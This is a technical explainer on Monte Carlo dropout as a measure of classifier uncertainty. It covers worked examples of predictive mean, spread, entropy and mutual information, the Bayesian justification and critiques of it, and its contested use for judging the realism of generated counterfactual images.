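# Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of model confidence, and its use in judging whether generated images look realistic

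## Classifier confidence, dropout and the realism of generated images

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates the uncertainty of a neural network's output. The user runs one input through the network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, then looks at the average and spread of the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named the method and gave it a mathematical justification in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Some researchers who generate images with neural networks have since used it to check whether a generated image looks realistic, which is quite different from what the method computes.

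### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. The usual small example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) describes it as 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The 784 pixel values of an image pass through layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the correct labels of the training images receive higher probabilities.

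An image's latent representation at an inner layer is the list of that layer's activations. The layer just before the output matters most here because the final scores depend on the image only through it. Two images with nearly the same latent representation at that layer will get nearly the same probabilities, however different their pixels are.

The last layer computes one score per label, f₁ to f_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

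p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)]

Suppose a digit classifier gives a score of 5 to the label "4", 3 to "9" and 0 to each of the other eight digits. The exponentials of these scores are about 148, 20 and 1, so "4" gets a softmax probability of 0.84, "9" gets 0.11 and the rest get less than 0.01 each. Doubling every score raises the probability of "4" to 0.98. People usually call the largest probability the classifier's confidence.

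The softmax formula does not take into account whether an image resembles the training data. A high probability means only that one class scored much higher than the others. Because the probabilities sum to one for any image, a network whose only labels are the ten digits will divide them all among the digits even when the image is a photograph of a shoe.

### High probability without support in the data

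Gal and Ghahramani illustrate the problem with a sketch of a network that takes a single number as input and chooses between two classes. All the training data lie in a band in the middle of the input axis, so they constrain the learned function, drawn as a solid curve, only within that band. At x*, a point far outside the band, the softmax turns the curve's value into a probability of 1 for class 1. That probability ignores the other values the function might take, which the figure shows as a shaded area around the curve. Passing the whole area through the softmax better reflects the uncertainty at x*.

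The sketch is idealised, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something like it holds for a broad class of real networks. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the scores change at constant rates. In almost every direction, the gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit, so the softmax probability of the highest-scoring class tends to 1. The proof needs a mild condition, that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in a region. A more serious limitation is that it also needs inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values are limited to between 0 and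 1, so the theorem does not directly cover images, as Hein and his co-authors point out.

Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier on MNIST and recorded its average confidence on several sets of images. It was 0.991 on test digits, 0.821 on handwritten letters and 0.654 on pictures of clothing. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 0.1. The confidence was still of some use for spotting images that weren't digits. A randomly chosen digit received a higher value than a randomly chosen item of clothing about 97% of the time, and a higher value than a letter about 88% of the time. The researchers then took images of random noise and searched for changes that would raise the confidence, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The average rose to 1.000 on images with no visible resemblance to a digit.

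Softmax confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar pictures, but a search can find unfamiliar pictures on which it stays high. This is a particular problem for generated images, because some generation methods search for a picture that a classifier will put in a chosen class. Confident errors also occur on ordinary inputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs from the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, that a modern network wrongly labelled "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

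### Two kinds of uncertainty

The machine learning literature distinguishes two causes of uncertainty about a label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data themselves, and more data would not remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may think the two answers equally likely in each case, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

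If a digit classifier receives a photograph of a boot, its uncertainty is epistemic, because the training set contained nothing similar. Adding labelled boots to the training set and retraining would reduce that uncertainty. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 produces aleatoric uncertainty, because the image itself is ambiguous. Even after training on another million digits, the best available answer would still be something like 0.5 for each.

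Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested these two cases in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They generated ambiguous digits by blending two real ones, trained networks on clean and ambiguous digits together, and then tested the networks on images of clothing. They measured softmax entropy, which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the labels and low when nearly all of it is on one label. The entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For clothing it ranged from low to high, and networks trained on the same data could give different values for the same picture.

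Variation in the predictions of networks that fit the training data about equally well is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which a single softmax output cannot measure. These networks will give similar predictions where the training data constrain the answer, and they can also all assign similar probabilities to 4 and 9 for an ambiguous handwritten digit. Their predictions can differ where the data don't constrain the answer. The drawback of this method is that it requires training several networks.

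The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is set up. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, a recording of the pen's movement might show which digit the writer of the scrawl intended. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that what counts as reducible depends on what one defines as knowledge. When the input is fixed as a grid of pixels, though, the boot and the scrawl remain different problems.

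### Dropout as a training method

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, in which a network performs well on its training data but poorly on new data. A large network can fit a small training set in many ways, most of which rely on quirks of that set. Its units come to depend on one another's exact behaviour, in combinations that work for the training images but fail on others.

Hinton and colleagues broke up these combinations by randomly setting hidden units (units between the input and the output) to zero during training. Each time a training image went through the network, every hidden unit had a 0.5 probability of being set to zero, independently of the others, so any unit that another worked with might be missing. On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors on the 10,000 test images. Dropout with a cap on the size of the weights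 reduced this to about 130, and dropping a random 20% of the input pixels as well reduced it to about 110.

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave a fuller account two years later in *Dropout*. Switching off a random set of units leaves a smaller, "thinned" network. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ of these, all sharing the same weights. Each training image trains one drawn at random, and most are never drawn. Dropout in effect trains all of them with little more computation than training a single network.

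After training, practitioners normally switch dropout off. All the units are then present, so the next layer would receive larger inputs than it did in training unless the weights were scaled down. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 and feeds the next layer through a weight of 3. If dropout zeroes half of the units at random, this unit contributes 6 on half of the passes and 0 on the rest, an average of 3. With dropout off, halving the weight to 1.5 makes the unit contribute 3 every time. In general, practitioners multiply the weights by the probability of keeping a unit. Srivastava and colleagues call that probability p, but "dropout rate" here means the probability of zeroing a unit, so with a rate of 0.2 the weights are multiplied by 0.8.

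The scaled-down network approximates the average prediction of all the thinned networks, and Hinton and colleagues found that in practice it performs about as well as averaging over many of them. It gives the same probabilities every time it receives the same image, and it doesn't show how much the thinned networks' predictions differ. MC dropout shows this by leaving dropout on after training and repeating the forward pass, the computation of an output from an input, so that each pass uses a different thinned network. Researchers dispute whether differences among thinned networks' predictions are a fair substitute for differences among those of separately trained networks.

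### Generated images and counterfactual explanations

A generator is a neural network that takes in a list of numbers, usually drawn at random, and returns an image. It is often trained against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones, and the two together are called a generative adversarial network. Papers often call the generator's input "latent" too, but it is different from a classifier's latent representation, which the classifier computes from an image.

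Some people use generators to explain classifiers. Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, give the example of a refused loan. A factual explanation would be that an earlier customer with the same profile was also refused, while a counterfactual explanation would be that a slightly smaller request would have succeeded. A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image, made to show what would change the classifier's answer. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a classifier has labelled a handwritten 8 as a 3, and the counterfactual redraws the strokes until the label becomes 8. The viewer can then see which parts of the original shape kept the classifier from recognising it as an 8.

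The explanation only works if the altered picture looks like an 8 that someone might have written. Tiny changes to individual pixels can also flip a label, and Kenny and Keane show an image altered this way beside their own. The classifier now labels it correctly, but a person cannot see what has changed and learns nothing about the error. A search can also produce a picture unlike anything in the data, from which the viewer learns how the classifier treats a nonsensical input but little about real digits. Anyone offering a counterfactual image as an explanation therefore wants evidence that it is realistic, or "plausible", as this literature calls it.

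Asking people is the direct way to get that evidence, but it is slow and has to be repeated for each new method. Kenny and Keane followed the already common practice of using closeness to the training data as a proxy for plausibility. They scored their images by MC dropout and by distance to the nearest training image.

### Three questions about one image

A check of this kind can answer three different questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

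MC dropout gives direct evidence of how confident one classifier is in its output. However, a classifier can be confident about an unrecognisable picture, as with the altered noise images, where confidence averaged 1.000, and unsure about a real one, since a person may have written the scrawl that looks like both a 4 and a 9.

Checking whether an image is close to the training data requires a measure of distance and a choice of whether to compare pixels or latent representations. This distance can be a poor guide to realism. A genuine digit in unusual handwriting can be far from every training example, and a training image with a few stray dots added stays close to its original but still looks tampered with.

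How realistic an image looks to people is the extent to which they could take it for a genuine example of what it depicts. No calculation on the classifier can show this without some evidence linking the calculation to what people see.

That link can be weak even for digits. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to relabel ordinary MNIST digits and the blended digits that Mukhoti and his co-authors had generated, whose original labels came from a classifier. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The majority label changed for about 3% of the ordinary digits and about 33% of the blended ones. Part of that gap is to be expected, because a majority of six is unstable when the image is designed to be ambiguous. But when Pavlovic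 and colleagues trained networks on the classifier-made labels, the networks' confidence also barely correlated with how often people were unsure. The correlation was much stronger for networks trained on the human labels. The study covers small networks and one way of generating digits, and it asked people which digit they saw, not whether the image looked real. It does show that a classifier's probabilities for generated images can differ from human perception, so anyone who uses them as evidence of realism has to test that link with people.

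## How repeated dropout passes give a mean and a spread

MC dropout leaves the trained weights unchanged. For one image, the procedure is:

1. For every unit in a layer with dropout, draw a 0 with probability equal to the dropout rate and a 1 otherwise. This list of zeros and ones is the mask.
2. Run the image through the network, multiplying each of those units' activations by its entry in the mask, and store the softmax probabilities.
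3. Draw a fresh mask and run the image again, until there are T stored outputs.
4. Summarise the T outputs, usually by their mean and standard deviation.

"Monte Carlo" means estimating a quantity by random sampling. Here the quantity is the average prediction over all possible dropout masks, weighted by each mask's probability. There are far too many masks to run the network with every one, so the method estimates the average from T masks drawn at random.

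The repeated passes need the same scaling as the training passes. One convention is to shrink the weights after training. Many programs instead enlarge the surviving activations during training, dividing them by the probability of keeping a unit, and change nothing afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the two conventions are equivalent. Under either convention, zeroing half of the units and also halving the weights shrinks the next layer's inputs twice.

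### The mean and the variance

Write ŷ₁ to ŷ_T for the outputs of the T passes. The predictive mean is their ordinary average:

mean = (1/T) (ŷ₁ + … + ŷ_T)

For regression, where a network predicts a quantity such as a temperature instead of a class, Gal and Ghahramani estimate the variance of the prediction as

variance = 1/τ + [(1/T) (ŷ₁² + … + ŷ_T²) − mean²]

The part in square brackets is the variance of the outputs across passes. The extra term, 1/τ, stands for noise in the measurements themselves, which would remain even if the network had learned the right function exactly. The number τ is called the precision, and it depends on the training settings:

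τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ)

Here r is the dropout rate, N is the number of training examples and λ is the weight decay, which sets how strongly training penalizes large weights. The user chooses the length-scale l to express how quickly the output should vary with the input. In their regression tests, Gal and Ghahramani searched for the τ that worked best on held-out data and used the formula to set the weight decay.

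Suppose five passes predict temperatures of 19, 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. Their mean is 21 and their variance is 2. With a dropout rate of 0.1, a length-scale of 1, 1,000 training examples and a weight decay of 0.001, τ is 0.45 and the noise term, 1/τ, is about 2.2. Adding this to the variance of the passes gives a total variance of 4.2. The standard deviation is therefore 2.1 degrees, compared with 1.4 from the passes alone. The noise term is the same for every input, so it makes all the predictions less certain but doesn't change which is the least certain.

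Image studies normally leave this term out. They follow the softmax probability of one class, p₁ to p_T over the passes, and report its mean m (MC-Mean) and its standard deviation s (MC-Std):

s = √{ (1/T) [(p₁ − m)² + … + (p_T − m)²] }

A classifier does not need a separate noise term, because each softmax output already allows for ambiguity in the label. For example, if a pass gives one class a probability of 0.6, the other classes share the remaining 0.4.

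Some software divides by T − 1 instead of T to compute a standard deviation. This makes the result 0.5% larger with 100 passes and 12% larger with five, so anyone comparing small published spreads needs to know which version the researchers used.

### The average and the single scaled pass

The usual single pass with scaled weights only approximates the average over thinned networks. In a network small enough to list every dropout mask, averaging the outputs over all the masks shows how far off the approximation can be.

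In a classifier with two classes and dropout only before its last layer, the softmax probability for class 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is the class 1 score minus the class 2 score. If four units feed the last layer and each adds 1 to g, a single pass with dropout off gives g = 4 and a class 1 probability of 0.98.

Suppose the dropout rate is 0.5 and the contribution of every surviving unit is doubled. There are 16 equally likely masks. One leaves no units, four leave one, six leave two, four leave three and one leaves all four. These give gaps of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and class 1 probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.98, 0.998 and very nearly 1. The mean probability over the 16 masks is 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

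The average gap is exactly 4, the same as in the single pass, but the average probability is lower because the softmax curve flattens as it approaches 1. A mask that lowers the gap from 4 to 2 reduces the probability by 0.10, while one that raises it to 6 adds less than 0.02. In deeper networks with dropout in several layers, every ReLU can add another error. If a ReLU receives +2 on half of the passes and −2 on the rest, its average output is 1, but its output for the average input of 0 is 0.

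How much the two methods differ depends on how many units share the work. If a hundred units each add 0.04 to the gap, the single pass still gives 0.98, but now the average over masks is also about 0.98 and the spread is below 0.01. In general, when dropout comes only before the last layer,

variance of the gap = [r / (1 − r)] × (c₁² + … + c_n²)

where r is again the dropout rate and c_j is the amount that unit j adds to the gap when dropout is off. A few large contributions produce a much larger variance than many small ones with the same total. The training images don't appear in this formula. They affect the spread only through the weights that training produced, so it takes a further argument or an experiment to show that the spread is larger for images unlike the training data.

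In practice averaging sometimes predicts better than the single pass as well. Gal and Ghahramani report smaller errors from averaging in their regression tests.

### Entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio

The mean and standard deviation describe one class at a time. Other summaries use the probabilities of all K classes. Predictive entropy applies the softmax entropy formula to the averaged probabilities, m₁ to m_K:

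H = −(m₁ ln m₁ + … + m_K ln m_K)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally probable, at 0.69 nats for two classes and 2.30 for ten. A high value can mean that every pass spread its probability across several classes, or that each pass gave one class most of the probability but the class differed between passes.

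Mutual information separates these two cases. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual passes:

mutual information = H(average of the outputs) − average of H(each output)

If all passes give identical probabilities, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero, no matter how evenly those probabilities are spread across the classes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) presents this as the standard way to divide total uncertainty, counting the average entropy of the passes as aleatoric and the mutual information as epistemic. That division depends on how the problem is set up.

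The variation ratio uses only the most probable class from each pass. It is one minus the share of passes that favour the most common of these classes. If 80 of 100 passes favour "4" and the rest favour "9", the variation ratio is 0.2. This is easy to understand, but it ignores how strongly each pass favours its class, so a pass that gives "4" a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that gives it 0.99.

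Gal and Ghahramani suggest entropy or variation ratios for classifiers. Mutual information is also common for detecting out-of-distribution images. For instance, Ray (2026) computes it from 20 passes in *Don't Collapse Your Features*.

### Three images

Suppose a two-class classifier runs five times on each of three images. On image A, the probability of class 1 is 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.60. On image B it is 0.70 every time, and on image C it is 0.16 every time.

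| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean, class 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Predictive spread | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Variation ratio | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

For image A, the deviations from the mean are 0.25, 0.20, −0.50, 0.15 and −0.10. Their squares add up to 0.385, and more than half of that comes from the third pass, the only one that favoured class 2. Dividing the sum by five gives a variance of 0.077, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is 0.28.

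The five passes on image A have entropies of 0.20, 0.33, 0.50, 0.42 and 0.67 nats, which average 0.42. The averaged prediction, 0.70 against 0.30, has an entropy of 0.61 nats, so the mutual information is 0.61 − 0.42 = 0.19 nats.

Images A and B have the same mean and the same predictive entropy, so anyone who looked only at those two numbers would treat them alike. The thinned networks make different predictions for A, but they all make the same uncertain prediction for B.

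Image C also has no spread, and every thinned network gives class 1 a low probability. If C is a counterfactual image meant to show class 1, the zero spread means only that it failed in the same way on every pass. A small spread can therefore accompany a high, intermediate or low mean, so a study that reports the spread should always give the mean for the same class next to it.

The mean and spread don't show how the outputs are distributed. An image that received 0.98 on half of its passes and 0.42 on the other half would have the same mean and spread as image A, although its outputs fall into two clear groups. Gal and Ghahramani expect the predictions under dropout to form several clusters, and they warn that the mean and variance give only a glimpse of them. A range of two standard deviations either side of the mean, which people often use for regression, doesn't make sense here either.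 For image A that range runs from 0.14 to 1.26, and no probability can be above 1. Keeping the individual outputs, or at least plotting a sample of them, avoids both problems.

The measures of disagreement can also rank images differently. Suppose one image gets 0.40 and 0.60 on alternate passes, and another gets 0.78 and 0.98. Both have a spread of 0.10, but the mutual information is 0.02 nats for the first and 0.05 for the second, because a change in probability affects entropy more near 0 or 1 than near the middle. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related criticism by Wimmer and colleagues, who showed that mutual information can stay low when the individual predictions are all vague but still differ. An alternative is to compare the outputs in pairs and average the differences. This is slower, since 100 passes make 10,000 ordered pairs, and some versions become unstable when one pass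 gives a class almost no probability.

### How the mean limits the spread

A probability can't go above 1, so when the mean is close to 1, the individual outputs can't vary much.

For any number p between 0 and 1, p² is at most p. The average of the squared outputs is therefore at most the average of the outputs, which is the mean m. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

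s² ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m), and s ≤ √[m(1 − m)]

The spread can be as large as 0.50 when the mean is 0.50. This limit falls to 0.46 at a mean of 0.70, 0.30 at 0.90 and 0.22 at 0.95. The spread must be below 0.10 at a mean of 0.99, and below 0.04 at 0.999. The limit is symmetrical around a mean of 0.50, so the spread must also be below 0.10 at a mean of 0.01.

The spread reaches the limit only when every output is exactly 0 or 1. With 100 passes and a mean of 0.99, that would require 99 outputs of 1 and one of 0. Ten passes can't produce this pattern. The most variable set of ten outputs with a mean of 0.99 has nine of 1 and one of 0.9, and its spread is only 0.03. (When the software divides by T − 1, the limit is slightly higher, by about 5% for ten passes.)

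The distance from the limit has a meaning of its own. The quantity m(1 − m) is the variance of a yes-or-no label drawn from the averaged prediction, and it splits exactly into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p_t(1 − p_t) + s²

The average on the right measures the uncertainty within individual passes, and s² measures the variation between them. For image A, the total of 0.21 consists of 0.133 within passes and 0.077 between them. For image B, all of the 0.21 is within passes. Gillis and Trappenberg give the equivalent formula for ensembles of regression networks, where the total variance is the mean of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means.

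Studies of generated images usually report averages over many images, and the limit applies to those averages too. Drawn as a graph, √[m(1 − m)] is a half-circle standing on the line from 0 to 1. The curve is concave, which means that a straight line joining any two of its points never rises above it. Averaging the heights of several points on a concave curve therefore gives at most the height of the curve at their average position. If image i has mean m_i and spread s_i, then

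average of s_i ≤ average of √[m_i(1 − m_i)] ≤ √[M(1 − M)]

where M is the average of the means. For example, if half the images have a mean of 1.00 and half have a mean of 0.98, the individual limits are 0 and 0.14. These average 0.07, which is below the limit of just under 0.10 for a mean of 0.99.

So when a method's images have an average MC-Mean of 0.99, their average MC-Std must be below 0.10, whatever the images look like. Much of the low spread therefore follows from the high mean, and the two are not independent signs of success. The spread can add more information when the means are moderate, or when two methods have nearly equal means but different spreads.

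### How many passes to run

A second set of T masks would give a slightly different mean. The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation of a single pass divided by the square root of T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many passes. If the true standard deviation for image A were 0.28, the standard error of its mean would be about 0.09 with 10 passes, 0.03 with 100 and 0.009 with 1,000. In the worst case, a standard deviation of 0.50, the figures would be about 0.16, 0.05 and 0.016.

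As T grows, the standard error shrinks, but the predictive spread settles at a fixed value, the amount by which predictions vary across all possible masks. More passes only improve the estimate of that value. If the outputs followed a bell curve, the estimated spread would typically be off by about 22% with 10 passes, 7% with 100 and 2% with 1,000.

Probabilities close to 1 often don't follow a bell curve, and a few unusual masks can then account for nearly all of the spread. Suppose one mask in a hundred gives a probability of 0 and all the others give 1. The true mean is 0.99 and the spread is 0.0995. Ten passes would miss the unusual masks about 90% of the time, and the user would record a mean of 1 and a spread of 0. When the predicted probability is close to 1, a small number of passes can easily make the network look steadier than it is.

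Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth graphs of their regression results, but found that 10 were enough for a reasonable estimate of the mean and uncertainty. They used 100 on a digit classifier. The number of passes needed depends on how small a difference must be detected. If two images each have a single-pass standard deviation of 0.28, the difference between their means has a standard error of about 0.04 even after 100 passes on each, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. Averages over hundreds of images vary much less because the errors from independent masks largely cancel.

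Running more passes cannot correct a problem with the network itself, so if a classifier is badly trained, even a thousand passes will only give an accurate average of its bad predictions.

### Setting up the network

Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian justification assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Most image classifiers don't have dropout before every layer because, as they acknowledge, ordinary dropout after convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) had made some networks less accurate. They report that averaging repeated passes gave much better results for some networks with dropout throughout. But their own digit classifier had dropout only before its last layer, and Ray placed a single dropout layer, with a rate of 0.5, before the last layer of an 18-layer image classifier.

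With this arrangement, the network computes the same latent representation of an image on every pass, and the masks change only how the last layer uses it. Two images with the same latent representation must have the same mean and spread, apart from sampling error. If the earlier layers have lost the details that make a picture look wrong to a person, dropout after them cannot restore those details. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a study by Brosse and colleagues in which last-layer dropout clearly improved on a single softmax output but gave only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

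Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations to keep them in a steady range. During training, these layers compute the scale from the group of images being processed, and afterwards they use stored averages. Software usually has one switch that puts the entire network into training or evaluation mode. Using that switch to turn dropout back on also returns the batch normalisation layers to training mode, so the output for one image depends on which other images are in its group. In common software, the stored averages also change with every pass. Putting the network in evaluation mode and then turning on only the dropout layers avoids both problems.

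Dropout is easy to add to a network that was trained without it, and repeated passes will then produce a mean and a spread. But the network was never trained to predict well with units missing, so differences between passes may only reflect the damage from removing them. The user also has to choose a dropout rate without one from training to go by, whereas a network trained with dropout has weights adapted to a particular rate. In the formula for the variance of the gap, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine for the same weights and image. For networks trained without dropout, Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative called the last-layer Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights of the last layer, with a width that depends on how sharply the training error rises as those weights change.

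The same spread can mean different things in different models. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of an input with a standard deviation of 5, which indicates great uncertainty in a model where nearly all other inputs have values between 0.2 and 2, but relative confidence in one where most have values between 10 and 15. They suggest ranking each new input's standard deviation against those of the training set. Softmax probabilities avoid the worst of this problem because their standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, but the dropout rate and the placement of the dropout layers still affect it. The raw spreads of two sets of generated images are comparable only if the same classifier, with the same settings, scored both.

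MC dropout adds no computation to training a network that already uses dropout, but every prediction needs T passes instead of one. Scoring 10,000 images with 100 passes each takes a million passes. An ensemble of five separately trained networks takes five times as much computation to train but needs only five passes per image, so it can require less computation overall when there are a great many images to score. The T passes don't depend on one another, and Gal and Ghahramani note that running them at the same time takes no longer than a single pass, provided the hardware has room for them. If dropout comes only before the last layer, the user can compute the latent representation once, store it and repeat only the final step, so even 1,000 passes take little computation.

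## The Bayesian reading of dropout and the dispute over it

The spread over dropout passes measures how much a network's output changes when some of its units are missing. Epistemic uncertainty depends on what the training data leave open, so using the spread to measure it requires an argument. Gal and Ghahramani supplied one by deriving ordinary dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference. Some later accounts state the conclusion without reservation. The review *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), for example, describes training with dropout and weight decay as "performing proper variational inference at no extra cost". Other researchers have questioned almost every step of the derivation.

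### The posterior over weights

Bayesian statistics represents knowledge as a probability distribution over possible explanations and updates it as data arrive. For a neural network, the possible explanations are the settings of its weights, W. The user first chooses a prior distribution, often a bell curve centred on zero for each weight, which makes very large weights improbable. The likelihood of a setting is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the observed training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

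posterior(W) = likelihood(W) × prior(W) / Z

Z is the total of likelihood × prior over every possible setting, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. To predict the label of a new image, a Bayesian averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the predictions differ among settings that are still probable under the posterior.

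In a model with one weight, the posterior should narrow around one value as data accumulate. Suppose y = wx plus noise with a variance of 1, every measurement is taken at x = 1, and the prior for w has a variance of 1. After N measurements, the posterior for w is a bell curve with a variance of 1/(1 + N), which is 0.10 after nine measurements and 0.01 after 99.

No such formula exists for a real network, and there are too many possible weight settings to try them all. A small digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,400 weights, so testing just two values for each would take 2⁷⁹⁴⁰⁰ runs. Z and the weighted average therefore cannot be computed exactly.

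Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(W), chosen from a family that is easy to sample. It looks for the member of the family closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log[q(W) / posterior(W)] over settings drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Substituting Bayes' rule gives

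KL(q, posterior) = log Z − average of log likelihood(W) + KL(q, prior)

Z is still unknown, but it doesn't depend on q, so the user can ignore it and minimise the other two terms. The likelihood term favours weights that fit the data, and KL(q, prior) penalises moving q away from the prior.

### From the variational objective to the dropout loss

Gal and Ghahramani choose a q that sets random columns of each weight matrix to zero. They write each matrix as W = M diag(z), where M contains trainable numbers and z is a dropout mask. Each entry of z is 1 with probability p, which is one minus the dropout rate. Column j contains the weights that carry unit j's activation to the next layer, so zeroing that column has the same effect as switching off unit j. If M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), dropping the second unit leaves (1, 0) and (3, 0). Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as drawing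 a dropout mask. The user fixes p, and training adjusts only M.

The likelihood term is a sum over the N training examples, and each part is an average over all possible masks. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each average from a single random mask, drawn anew for every example, which is how ordinary dropout training already works. An estimate from one mask is noisy but correct on average, and the errors tend to cancel over many small training steps.

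The divergence from the prior is harder, because q puts all its probability on isolated points while the prior is a smooth curve. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each point with a very narrow bell curve of standard deviation σ. A column of weights then comes from one of two narrow curves, centred on its trained values with probability p and on zero otherwise. In a wide layer the two curves hardly overlap, so the divergence is roughly the weighted sum of what each curve would have on its own. For one weight with a standard bell-curve prior, a narrow curve centred on m has a divergence of

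½ (m² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

Only m² depends on the trained value. With the factor of p, each weight contributes pm²/2 plus a constant. Summing over the network gives a penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay.

Dividing everything by N and by the noise precision τ gives

loss = average prediction error + λ × (sum of squared weights), with λ = pl² / (2Nτ)

where l is the length-scale, which sets the width of the prior. This is the usual loss for training with dropout and weight decay, and the formula for λ is the earlier formula for τ rearranged. Classification works the same way, with the softmax loss as the prediction error and τ set to 1. On this account, anyone who has trained a network with dropout has already fitted q, and the repeated passes afterwards are samples from it.

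Gal and Ghahramani treat a layer as Bayesian only if dropout is applied before it. The other layers have a single best estimate for each weight, so a classifier with dropout only before its last layer has no distribution over the weights that compute its latent representation.

### The link to deep Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a covariance function, which specifies how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are related. Once fitted to data, the process gives a bell curve for the function's value at every input. With a common choice, the squared exponential covariance, these curves are narrow near the data and wider farther away. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one such process into another.

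Gal and Ghahramani claim that a network with dropout before every weight layer is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to a deep Gaussian process. It takes several steps to get from the process to that approximation:

1. The covariance function is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. They replace it with an average over K units, where K is the width of the layer.
2. Later layers need a different covariance function, which they estimate from a single random draw.
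3. The distribution q, with its randomly zeroed columns, replaces the true posterior.
4. The divergence term uses the approximation for wide layers, with σ so small that a computer treats the added noise as zero.

The first step already restricts the model considerably, because with K hidden units and fixed first-layer weights it can produce only weighted sums of K features. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential covariance is not limited to a finite number of features, so its uncertainty can rise again wherever data are missing.

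The link also doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will be right far from the data. A Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on its covariance function, which in a dropout network is determined by the activation function and the prior. For this reason, Gal and Ghahramani say the dropout model is not calibrated, meaning that the size of its uncertainty can't be taken at face value. They suggest the squared exponential covariance function for those who believe uncertainty should grow away from the data, but a ReLU network corresponds to a different one.

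Gal and Ghahramani note that the same derivation can be read without the Gaussian process, as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, which is a network with a prior over its weights. Most of the criticism concerns this reading.

### A spread that more data does not shrink

Osband (2016), in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, objected that the dropout distribution does not narrow as data accumulate. One weight is enough to see the problem. Let the output be wxz/p, where z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and dividing by p is the usual scaling. The variance of z is p(1 − p), so

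variance of the output = (w²x²/p²) × p(1 − p) = w²x²(1 − p)/p

With w = 2, x = 1 and p = 0.8, the variance is 1. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so it could affect the variance only by changing w.

In this model it doesn't change w either. If all the measurements are at x = 1 and have an average of ȳ, dropout training without weight decay minimises

(ȳ − w)² + w²(1 − p)/p

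plus a constant for the noise. The minimum is at w = pȳ, which gives an output variance of p(1 − p)ȳ². If ȳ is 10 and p is 0.8, the variance is 16 whether the average comes from ten measurements or ten million. The exact posterior variance in the earlier example fell to 0.01 after only 99.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected Osband's calculation of the best weights and worked out the case of K units that each contribute equally. With dropout rate r, the variance after training is

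K r(1 − r) ȳ² / [K(1 − r) + r]²

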